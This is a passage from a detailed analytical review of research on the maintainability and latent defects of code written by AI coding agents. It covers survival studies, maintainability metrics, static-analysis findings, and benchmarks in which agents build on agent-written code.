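In *Will It Survive?*, 35.6% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were in test files, compared with 24.1% of human lines. Developers change tests less often than other code. Adjusting for the code's location and each file's history removed about a quarter of the agents' advantage.

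In all of these studies, a line that nobody changes counts as a success, even if it contains a defect that nobody has found yet. Rahman and colleagues looked for signs that agents' code lasts because its defects take longer to surface. They reasoned that, if so, bug fixes would make up a larger share of the changes to it. They saw no such sign, but they could look only at defects that people had found by December 2025, five to twelve months after most of the merges. If vulnerabilities in that code last as long as vulnerabilities usually do, many of them would still be hidden.

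### Reviewed against unreviewed agent code

The studies in the table compare agents' code with people's. A team that wants to know whether it can stop reviewing agents' work needs to compare reviewed agent code with unreviewed agent code, and the two comparisons can give different results. Agents' PRs might need more fixes than people's because agents make more mistakes, or because maintainers checked agents' PRs less carefully. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, maintainers left agents' PRs unreviewed far more often than human ones in mid-2025. If the projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied were similar, missing review could explain some of the extra fixes they found.

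The closest to direct evidence comes from Xia and Miller, who looked for characteristics of projects where agents' code needed more maintenance. The share of PRs merged without review had the strongest association. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. If that held across the whole range, a project that merged half of its PRs unreviewed would have about a third more maintenance of agents' code than one that reviewed everything.

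This is weak evidence that review prevents later repairs. It compares whole projects, and those that skip review may also have less experienced developers or worse tests. Weaker testing was also associated with more maintenance, though that result could be due to chance. The maintenance measure also appears to include every kind of change, so new features could explain part of the difference.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared individual agent PRs across all projects and found that those that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within the same project, however, a PR with ten times as many reviews and comments had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. As in the Chrome data, riskier changes probably attracted more review, since PRs that took many commits to finish were also more likely to need fixing.

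Comparing the repair rates of reviewed and unreviewed PRs can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project merges 100 risky agent PRs and 100 easy ones. Without review, 10% of the risky PRs and 2% of the easy ones would need a later fix, and review halves both rates. If maintainers review 90 of the risky PRs and 10 of the easy ones, about 4.6% of the reviewed PRs would need a fix, compared with 2.8% of the unreviewed ones, even though review reduced the need for fixes in both groups.

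| | Risky PRs | Easy PRs | Expected fixes | Share needing a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 90 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6% |
| Not reviewed | 10 | 90 | 2.8 | 2.8% |

The unreviewed PRs look safer, even though review halved the number of fixes needed in the PRs that maintainers reviewed. A researcher could reduce this problem by comparing PRs of similar size and type, but maintainers often decide what to review based on knowledge that doesn't appear in the records.

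A team could avoid the problem by choosing at random which agent PRs a person must review. If 4% of unreviewed PRs needed a fix within a month and review halved that, the team would need about 1,100 PRs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Bashi AI was merging in October 2026, collecting them would take about four months, plus a month to see whether the last PRs needed fixes. For defects that take a year to surface, the wait would be much longer.

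## Do maintainability metrics warn of later failure?

Waiting for defects to surface is slow, whereas programs can calculate maintainability metrics from the code on the day a team merges it. Several of these metrics have risen in projects that adopted AI coding tools, but they only weakly predict later failure. Files with poor scores tend to have more defects, partly because long files usually score worse and contain more defects. In one study of commercial software, however, most defects were in files with good scores. In a controlled experiment, developers who extended AI-assisted code had no clear disadvantage compared with those who extended code written without AI.

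### What the metrics count

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through code. For a single function, it is one plus the number of places where the code can branch. Three `if` statements in a row give a score of 4, and so do three nested inside one another, although most people find the nested version harder to follow. Cognitive complexity, from the company that makes the static analyser SonarQube, is meant to reflect that added difficulty. It adds a point for each branch and another for each level of nesting around it, so the three statements score 3 in a row and 6 when nested.

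Halstead volume measures the amount of code regardless of its layout. If N is the total number of operators and operands, and n is the number of different ones, the volume is

V = N log₂(n)

The line `total = total + price` has five symbols, four of them different, so its volume is 10.

Duplication is usually the share of lines that belong to blocks appearing more than once. Churn is the number of lines that developers add, change or delete over a period.

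The Maintainability Index combines volume, cyclomatic complexity (CC) and lines of code (LOC) into one score, where higher is better:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln(LOC)

For code with a volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10 and 100 lines, this gives

171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 74.6 = 58.2

Length accounts for most of the deduction. Doubling the complexity alone would lower the score by only 2.3 points, while doubling the number of lines, and the volume with it, would lower it by about 15. A score of 58 is also hard to interpret. Under thresholds that Hewlett-Packard engineers proposed in the 1990s, anything below 65 is hard to maintain. Microsoft's Visual Studio rescales the index to a maximum of 100, which turns 58 into 34, and rates anything from 20 upwards as good.

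None of these metrics can detect an ordinary mistake. The shop's faulty delivery rule uses `>` in place of `>=` but has the same length, branches and volume as the correct one, so both score the same on every metric. The metrics also miss much of what makes code hard to change.

| Metric | What it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | Nesting, misleading names, reliance on distant code |
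| Cognitive complexity | Whether a reader can tell what the code is for |
| Halstead volume | Whether the same symbols are in a sensible order |
| Duplication | Two pieces of code that do the same job in different words |
| Churn | Whether a change was a repair or a new feature |
| Maintainability Index | Anything that its three inputs miss |

*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) treats cyclomatic complexity as an indicator, not a validated measure, of maintainability. It suggests that better measures could come from how often changes fail, how long developers take to modify code after a failure, and how much effort review takes. According to the review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), most studies infer maintainability from code smells and style violations and don't measure later maintenance work.

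Functional tests miss some maintainability problems. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) gave AI coding tools tasks with a hidden maintainability requirement, such as reusing a function that already existed. Of 483 attempts, 36.2% passed the functional tests and met the requirement, while 13.3% passed the tests but broke the requirement. So more than a quarter of the solutions that passed the tests would have made the code harder to maintain.

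### Warnings in AI-written commits

Liu and colleagues used static analysis to count problems in 302,600 AI-written commits from 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars. They included only commits with explicit traces of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. For each commit, they ran the same analysers on the changed files immediately before and after the commit. If a problem was new and on a line the commit had changed, they attributed it to the commit and checked whether it was still in the latest version of the project.

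The analysis found 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% correctness issues and 4.7% security issues. They came from 9.1% of the commits, which averaged 17.5 issues each. The share of commits with at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, although people may use these tools for different work.

Correctness issues were especially concentrated. All 28,931 came from 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total. Undefined names made up 82% of these issues. One missing definition can cause a warning on every line that uses the name, so the number of warnings is a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

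Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. All 99 commits they could verify came from the assistant in question. Of 99 sampled issues, 85.9% were real, so the full count probably includes tens of thousands of false alarms. The sample contained only issues that the analysers had reported, so it can't show how many they missed. It also provides little evidence about correctness issues, because a typical sample of 99 would contain only about six of them.

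The AI commits fixed slightly more smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748). But they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that assistants are good at simple, repetitive clean-up but struggle with changes that require a deeper understanding of the program. The small net improvement in smells could also come from the counting rules. A new issue counted only if it was on a changed line, but an old one counted as fixed whenever it disappeared, even if the commit had just deleted the code around it.

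Counts of security issues depend heavily on the definition. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) found at least one security smell in 38.9% of 4,022 agent PRs, whereas 1.7% of the commits that Liu and colleagues studied introduced a security issue. Sakib and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and 82.3% of the smells it found concerned the software supply chain, the outside code and services that a project relies on. People, not agents, had introduced 67.6% of the genuine passwords and keys that leaked in these PRs. Automated checks and reviewers missed 81.1% of those leaks before the merge.

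### How many of the issues remain?

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. This figure is uncertain despite the large number of issues. In a sample of 99 issues, their program labelled survival correctly for 84.8%, but judging by the published error rates, it labelled about 45 of them as surviving, twice the share in the full data. Depending on how one applies those error rates to the full data, the true rate could be around 16% or around 33%.

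The surviving issues aren't necessarily latent defects. Anyone who ran the same analysers would see them, so many may remain because maintainers don't think they matter. But some could still cause failures. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool, and the line was still there when Liu and colleagues checked. The request works while the other service responds, but if that service stalls, the program could wait forever.

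The total number of surviving issues had passed 100,000 by February 2026. Liu and colleagues treat this growth as a sign that debt is accumulating, but people were also using AI much more, which could explain some of it. Their figures allow a rough check of this explanation.

| Age of the issues | AI commits | Issues per commit | Surviving issues per commit | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
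| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 1.6 | 0.35 | 21.3% |

From the second row to the last, which both cover three months, surviving issues tripled while commits grew 2.6 times, so most of the growth came from more commits. The newer issues had also had less time to be fixed. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by 2025 and that the share was rising. Commits made with agents were also larger than human ones, so each contained more code that could trigger warnings.

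The oldest group does not have the lowest survival, as it would if maintainers had kept clearing issues at a steady rate. This could mean that maintainers fix most issues soon or not at all. But the groups come from different mixes of projects and tools, so the pattern may mean little.

Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline because undetected AI use would make any "human" group unreliable. Their results therefore can't show whether people introduce issues in a smaller share of commits than 9.1%, or whether those issues stay in the code for less time. They do show that a team can't rely on someone fixing issues later.

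### Projects before and after they adopt AI

Following whole projects over time provides a rough baseline. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) used an interrupted time series on 1,091 open-source Python repositories. This method fits the trend before an event and tests whether it changes afterwards. After generative AI spread, code debt grew faster in small and medium projects but remained stable in large ones. In the large projects, architectural debt fell faster than before while design debt rose, a difference that a single debt score could have hidden.

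With this design, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that researchers split data by date when they had no better signal. Agents now leave visible traces, so researchers can compare repositories that use them with repositories that don't.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured how projects changed after adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study matched 806 repositories that had added a Cursor configuration file with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. After adoption, static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%, relative to the matched projects. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be due to chance. Projects added far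 more code at first, but this gain disappeared after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

The warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise as a project grows. In a second model that adjusted for codebase size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. He et al. conclude that most of the extra warnings came from writing more code, but that Cursor's code was also inherently more complex. Their first model appears to have adjusted for lines of code too, so it isn't clear why the two models' estimates differ so much.

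This second analysis also gives some evidence that the metrics matter. Projects whose warnings or complexity rose tended to add less code the following month. But complexity would have had to rise roughly 300% to cancel the boost from Cursor, far more than it did. He and colleagues think many developers simply got frustrated and stopped using the tool. Adding less code also isn't a failure, and the study didn't track defects.

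*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied a similar design to projects that received their first agent PR. Warnings rose by about 18% and cognitive complexity by about 39%, and the increases persisted even where agents no longer sped up development. This is some evidence that the increases don't come only from writing more code. The effect on quality may depend on how teams use agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) finds that quality declined less after adoption in repositories with written instructions for agents, though careful teams may be more likely to write such instructions.

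Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for a stronger comparison, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, but no results yet. They plan to take issues that developers resolved before 2021, return each project to its state just before the fix, and ask agents to resolve the same issue without seeing the human solution. They will then compare the two versions with static analysis and track how debt would develop over successive releases.

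This design solves the baseline problem, since the human and the agent have the same task and nobody was using coding agents before 2021. But the models may have seen some of the human fixes during training. The outcomes are also mostly static metrics, so the study will show whether agents' code scores worse, but not whether it fails more often.

### Repetition that duplicate detectors miss

He et al. found no clear rise in duplication, but SonarQube usually counts a block as duplicate only if at least ten consecutive statements or 100 tokens match. An agent that doesn't know a function exists will probably write its own version with different code, which SonarQube can miss. Someone may later fix a bug in one version while the same bug stays latent in the other.

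In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of repetition using a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each PR, they compared every new function with every function already in the project and recorded the highest similarity. The average was 0.287 for agent PRs and 0.153 for human PRs. Conventional metrics showed almost no difference. In a wider sample of Python projects, the average change added about 24 lines for agents and 23 for people, and nearly all changes had low complexity.

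The redundancy result comes from 617 PRs in a single repository, crewAI. The score may also partly reflect PR size, because it uses the highest similarity in each PR, and a PR with 20 new functions has more chances of a close match than one with two. If PRs without new functions score zero, a group with many small fixes would have a low average even if its authors reused nothing. Huang and colleagues excluded functions that were only moved or renamed, but comparing PRs with the same number of new functions would be more convincing.

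Huang and colleagues also ran the review comments through a program that classifies emotions. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a human had written the PR. Comments on agent PRs scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, while those on human PRs scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues think reviewers relax because agents' code looks plausible, and so don't notice that it repeats existing code.

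The emotions in review comments are weak evidence that reviewers overlook repeated functions. A reviewer can politely ask an agent to reuse a function, and may see no point in getting angry at a machine. The program that labeled the emotions was also trained on ordinary English, so it could misread technical comments. To find out, researchers would need to check whether reviewers mentioned the repeated functions.

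### Do poor scores go with more defects?

The best-known evidence that maintainability metrics warn of later failure comes from Tornhill and Borg's *Code Red* (2022). They studied 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases using Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains certain code smells. Files in the worst category, "Alert", had about 15 times as many reported defects as "Healthy" files, and resolving an issue in them took 124% longer on average.

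Tornhill works at CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates Code Health, and Borg later joined the company. The codebases belonged to CodeScene customers, and the formula is proprietary. The comparison therefore deserves a close look, but these facts don't justify dismissing the result, and the researchers published anonymised data.

The main problem is that Tornhill and Borg counted defects per file without adjusting for file size. Code Health penalises oversized classes and functions, so Alert files are probably much longer than Healthy ones. If they were 15 times as long, the difference in defects per line would disappear. Tornhill and Borg checked that Code Health predicts issue resolution time better than lines of code do, but they didn't report the same check for defects. They also acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, because repeated bug fixes can make a file messier.

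Even if the 15-fold difference is accurate, it is less useful as a warning than it sounds. Multiplying the number of files by the average number of defects per file shows where the defects were.

| Category | Files | Defects per file | Share of all defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27,352 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Warning | 3,035 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Alert | 350 | 3.70 | 12% |

A team with little time for review would benefit from starting with the Alert files, which make up 1% of files and contain 12% of defects. But if it read only those files, it would miss the other 88% of defects.

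*Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019) reached a much less favourable conclusion about a different tool, SonarQube. It compared classes that broke at least one SonarQube rule with classes that broke none, using snapshots of 33 Apache Java projects taken every six months. Classes in the two groups had practically the same number of bug fixes per line of code, with an effect size of 0.005 on a scale where anything below 0.1 is negligible. SonarQube labels some rules "Bug" because breaking them should lead to a failure, but only one of the 36 such rules in the data was associated with more faults.

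This doesn't show that the rules are useless, because faults were very rare and the effect size compares every class in one group with every class in the other. If 1% of clean classes and 2% of the others had a fault, the others would have twice the risk, but the effect size would be only about 0.01. Lenarduzzi and colleagues also traced faults with SZZ, which is itself error-prone.

Combining the rules may work better than using them one by one. *Fault Prediction based on Software Metrics and SonarQube Rules* (2021), from the same research group, reports that the rules predict faults well in combination, including rules that SonarQube doesn't link to faults. However, the number of broken rules could predict faults partly because it tracks code length.

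Maintainability measurements also depend on the tool. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) had Cursor build ten applications averaging about 17,000 lines each, then checked them for design problems. CodeScene found 1,305 and SonarQube found 3,193, after the researchers removed 1,612 false alarms from SonarQube's results. Only 133 problems appeared in both lists, so a team that switched tools could get a mostly different list of problems for the same code.

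### How much does size explain?

Researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether maintainability metrics predict later failure. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2001 study by El Emam and colleagues in which several metrics predicted defective classes, but most of the links disappeared when the researchers controlled for class size. Later work found that complexity metrics track lines of code so closely that they add almost no information. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) concludes that such metrics are of doubtful value because size is much easier to measure.

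But size doesn't fully explain the link between these metrics and defects. The 2001 study covered only 174 classes from one telecommunications system. Tahir and colleagues tested seven metrics on 23 systems and found that size consistently accounted for part of the link for only one metric, the number of other classes that a class depends on. For the other six, the result varied by system. *Revisiting the size effect in software fault prediction models* (2021) reports that the strength of the link also changes with class size, so a threshold that works for large classes may not work for small ones.

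*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) compared metrics with experts' opinions of how maintainable Java files were. Its scores give the chance of ranking a hard-to-maintain file as worse than an easy one. Code Health scored 0.95, and so did a simple rule based on the number of lines. The average expert, judged against the experts' combined opinion, scored 0.83. Code Health can therefore match expert opinion very well and still add little to a line count. These scores also measure agreement with experts rather than how well a metric predicts later failures.

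Dividing by size can instead make very short files look worse than they are. In the same comparison, SonarQube rated a five-line file poorly because three of its lines contained smells, although the experts considered it easy to maintain.

Adjusting for code size can hide the harm of writing more code than a task needs. Suppose two agents add the same feature, one in 100 lines and the other in 300, and each leaves one defect per 100 lines. The second agent has left three defects instead of one, but adjusting for size makes the two look equal. The adjustment makes sense when testing whether complexity helps predict defects once length is known, but defects per completed task is a better measure for judging an agent.

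### Can other developers extend AI-assisted code?

Maintainability metrics are meant to predict how hard code will be to change, but researchers can also measure that difficulty directly. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each took one of these solutions, assigned at random, and developed it further without AI.

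The second group took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether or not the original code had been written with AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a further analysis suggested that any benefit from the original author's use of AI was small and very uncertain. In the first phase, people with an AI assistant had finished 30.7% faster at the median, so they saved time without visible harm to the next developer's work.

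This experiment is better evidence about maintainability than a smell count, because random assignment makes it unlikely that one kind of code went mostly to better developers. Borg and colleagues also registered their plan in advance. Borg was working at CodeScene by then, and its Code Health score was one of the quality measures, but the completion times don't depend on that score. The experiment found no significant difference, but it could have missed a small one, so the two kinds of code may not be equally maintainable.

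The larger limitation is that the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. The AI-assisted authors worked on a small application, and most were professionals who could follow the code as it was written. Each later developer made only one round of changes, so problems had little time to build up. Results could differ for a large codebase that agents have extended for months with nobody reading it. Static metrics may not reveal the problem there, since they did not explain later failures in CodeThread, a test of agents building on agent-written code.

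## What happens when agents build on agent-written code?

Agents complete slightly fewer tasks when they build on agent-written code than on human-written code. The gap was about five percentage points in two experiments that varied only who had written the earlier code, and in one of them it grew from one change to the next. Much of the gap seems to come from wrong behaviour that nobody had noticed, rather than from untidy code. Later agents may be able to repair such code with little effort, but only if someone finds out what is wrong with it.

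### One task, two versions of the code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeThread, a test based on four existing benchmarks whose tasks come from real projects. Each task includes a request for a change, the project's code at the time, and tests that show whether a solution works.

The researchers emptied the functions the request concerned, leaving only their names and inputs, and asked an agent to rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests and hadn't already fulfilled the request. This gave them two working versions of the project, one with the original human-written functions and one with the agent's. The same agent then attempted the request on both.

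The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent worked on agent-written code instead of human-written code. It covers the tasks common to all four models, and most of the task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
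| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. Several of these gaps mean little, because every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual is a single task and none on FeatBench exceeds two. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, where three models did clearly worse on agent code and GPT-5 did not. Pooling the results from each model's full set of tasks gives success rates of about 53% on human code and 48% on agent code.

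### Which differences mattered?

In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64.3% of them it was the human-written one. Agents vary from run to run, and Patel and colleagues ran each version only once, so many individual cases are probably due to chance, but chance alone would have split them about evenly between the two versions.

A logistic regression on the 405 cases with complete data tested which features made the human version more likely to be the successful one. The complexity and size of the inherited code made little difference. Its cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and line count all had odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no effect.

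Knowing whether the agent had changed how the functions checked their inputs or handled errors did help. When it had, the odds that the human version won a split case were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if the human version wins 60% of split cases when the agent has left this behaviour alone (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would win about 73% when the agent has changed it (odds of about 2.7 to 1).

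The human version was also more likely to win on easier tasks and on tasks where the agent's second change was longer on the agent code than on the human code. The longer change may be a symptom, since a struggling agent may write more.

All these features together explain little. The model's McFadden R² was 0.069, where 0 means no explanatory power and values closer to 1 mean more. An AI judge examined 262 cases where the agent succeeded only on the human version and the agent's rewritten functions differed from the originals in more than style. The difference remained after the second change in 85.9% of these cases, but the judge could connect it to the failing test in only 20.6%.

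### A silent default

An invented example shows how a change in error handling can pass today's tests and break a later change. Suppose a shop keeps a list of delivery prices for the countries it serves. A person and an agent each write the line that looks up the price:

```python
return RATES[country]             # the person's version
return RATES.get(country, 5.00)   # the agent's version
```

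The person's version and the agent's version both return the right price for every country on the list, and the tests use only those countries. For Norway, which isn't on the list, the person's version stops with an error, while the agent's returns £5.

Months later, someone asks an agent to add a message at checkout for customers in countries where the shop doesn't deliver. The agent writes code that catches the lookup error and shows the message. This works on the person's version, but on the agent's version the error never occurs, so the customer sees no message and the shop accepts an order it can't deliver.

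CodeThread includes real cases like this. A C function called `clusterManagerMoveSlot` originally returned zero when an operation failed, so that its caller could react. The agent's version printed certain errors and continued, and the test for the later change failed. In a TypeScript project, an agent gave a menu option a "disabled" setting that the human version didn't have, which stopped a dialog box from opening. When the agent later added another option, it gave that one the same setting, and all nine tests for the new feature failed.

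These examples don't separate cleanly into code that fails and code that is hard to change. The £5 default was already wrong when the agent wrote it, and the later request only exposed the error. CodeThread may therefore measure latent defects as much as maintainability, which would explain why complexity metrics predicted so little.

The experiment also favours human code because developers wrote the requests and tests with the human version in mind. An agent's version can fail because the agent made a different but defensible choice. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and the experiment covers only two steps. It also doesn't show how people would cope with the agents' code, although the developers in *Echoes of AI* had no clear disadvantage when they extended AI-assisted code.

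### Failures that agents inherit

CodeThread discards agent code that fails the existing tests. Of the 441 suitable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the results include only 186 to 233 per model. Some were dropped because the agent had already solved the later task, but the rest of the excluded work may contain most of the problems.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agents' own. Each attempt began in a fresh session, and the agents never saw the tests used to judge their work. Five agent systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of results.

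| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | All tests pass, on developers' code | All tests pass, on own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails a test from an earlier change | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

When the inherited code had passed every earlier test, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. When it had failed any of them, agents almost never fixed the failures, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with all tests passing. Inherited failures also made agents 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task.

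The agents had no instruction to look for old mistakes and couldn't see the failing tests, so many of these failures resemble latent defects in a real project. Others don't, because in 28% of cases the agent had produced no valid change, which a team would notice. In another 26%, the failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, so some of that code might have worked under a different name. But even when the only problem with the inherited code was that it gave wrong answers, the agents' completion rate on the new task was 4.4 percentage points lower.

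Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind lies mainly in these failures, not in code that is harder to maintain. That seems to conflict with CodeThread, where agent code passed the existing tests and still put agents at a disadvantage, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, for code that passed all earlier tests, the confidence interval for the new task alone runs from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better, so a modest disadvantage is still possible. CodeThread also had agents rewrite the functions that the next task concerned, while 55 of the 200 later changes in Pan and colleagues' experiment had no functional connection to the earlier ones. The projects in their experiment were small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python.

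### Longer sequences of changes

The gap in Pan and colleagues' results grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third, and no agent system completed all three changes without a failure in more than 24% of its sequences. Real projects go through thousands of changes, so even rare mistakes add up if nobody fixes them. If each change has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake and none are fixed, a project has a 37% chance of being free of mistakes after 100 changes.

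*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences of larger tasks, 98 in all from seven projects. Agents scored over 80% when they started each task from the developers' code, but no more than 38% when they worked through the sequence on their own code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents added new features at a fairly steady rate, but they also kept breaking old ones, and the breakages spread to tasks that depended on those features. Some of the fall may come from the difficulty of managing one very long job, which Pan and colleagues avoided by starting a new session for each task.

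*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) imitates a team that works in short cycles. In each of its 100 tasks, agents try to bring an old version of a project up to a later one, which took the developers an average of 233 days and 71 commits. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and then a "programmer" agent changes the code. A later release of *SWE-CI* has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

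The main measure, EvoScore, gives later rounds more weight:

e = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here γ is at least 1, and aᵢ is the share of the gap to the later version that the agents have closed after round i. It is negative if they have broken more than they fixed. Suppose one pair of agents is at 0.6 after each of three rounds, and another goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.0. Both pairs score 0.6 when γ = 1, but the second scores 0.77 when γ = 2.

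The results on broken tests are easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test, and only two, both Claude Opus models, managed more than half. However, the instructions forbade both agents to run the tests. A working agent would normally run them before submitting a change and could correct many of these mistakes, so the figures probably overstate how often agents break tests in practice. SWE-CI also has no runs that restart from human code, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the agents' own earlier decisions.

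### Does the code itself get worse?

In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents write programs from scratch and then extend them. Its 36 problems have three to eight stages each, 196 in total. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that ties everything to Python at the start will have a lot to rewrite. The agents see a description of what the program should do, but not the tests.

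Orlanski and colleagues measure "verbosity", the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, and "erosion", the degree to which complexity is concentrated in a few functions. They give each function a mass equal to its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, ten functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines each have a combined mass of 200. If the program's only other function has a complexity of 30 and 100 lines, its mass is 300 out of a total of 500, so erosion is 60%.

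Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages because the agent kept adding near-identical branches to it. No agent passed every stage of any problem.

Results for newer models, from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page in November 2026, are only a little better.

| Code by | Stages passing all tests so far | Stages passing their own tests | Stages passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
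|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| People (473 projects) | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the marking is strict, and a detail missed in an early stage counts against every later stage. GPT-6 Astra's code is now less verbose than the average human project, but its complexity is still much more concentrated.

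Erosion grew five times faster per step in agents' code than in human projects, according to the paper. But each agent step added a whole new set of features, while each human step was the gap between two sampled commits, often in a project that was already mature. Nobody has had people attempt the problems the agents were given.

Erosion also seems unlikely to cause the later failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages passing all tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5's code was much less eroded at a higher effort setting (0.50 against 0.70), yet the model passed slightly fewer stages. If erosion were the main cause of failure, reducing it should have helped. Perhaps the harm takes more than eight stages to appear, or the extra instructions distracted the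 agents from the task. For now, the result agrees with CodeThread's finding that complexity doesn't predict which code will cause trouble.

### Projects that agents wrote almost entirely

Two companies have described what happened when agents wrote a large program and people read little of it. Both accounts are self-reported and lack defect counts, but they include details that benchmarks can't provide.

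At OpenAI, the team behind the million-line application set priorities, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria and checked results. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied existing patterns, including poor ones, so they spread through the code. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but it couldn't keep up.

The engineers then wrote rules for the code and had Codex build automatic checks for many of them, such as limits on file size and on which parts of the program may depend on which. Background agents now look for code that breaks the rules and open small pull requests to correct it. People can review most of these in under a minute. One rule forbids agents from guessing the structure of incoming data, which should prevent some silent defaults. But the background agents can only find problems that someone has written a rule about.

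In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks and just under $20,000 writing a compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux.

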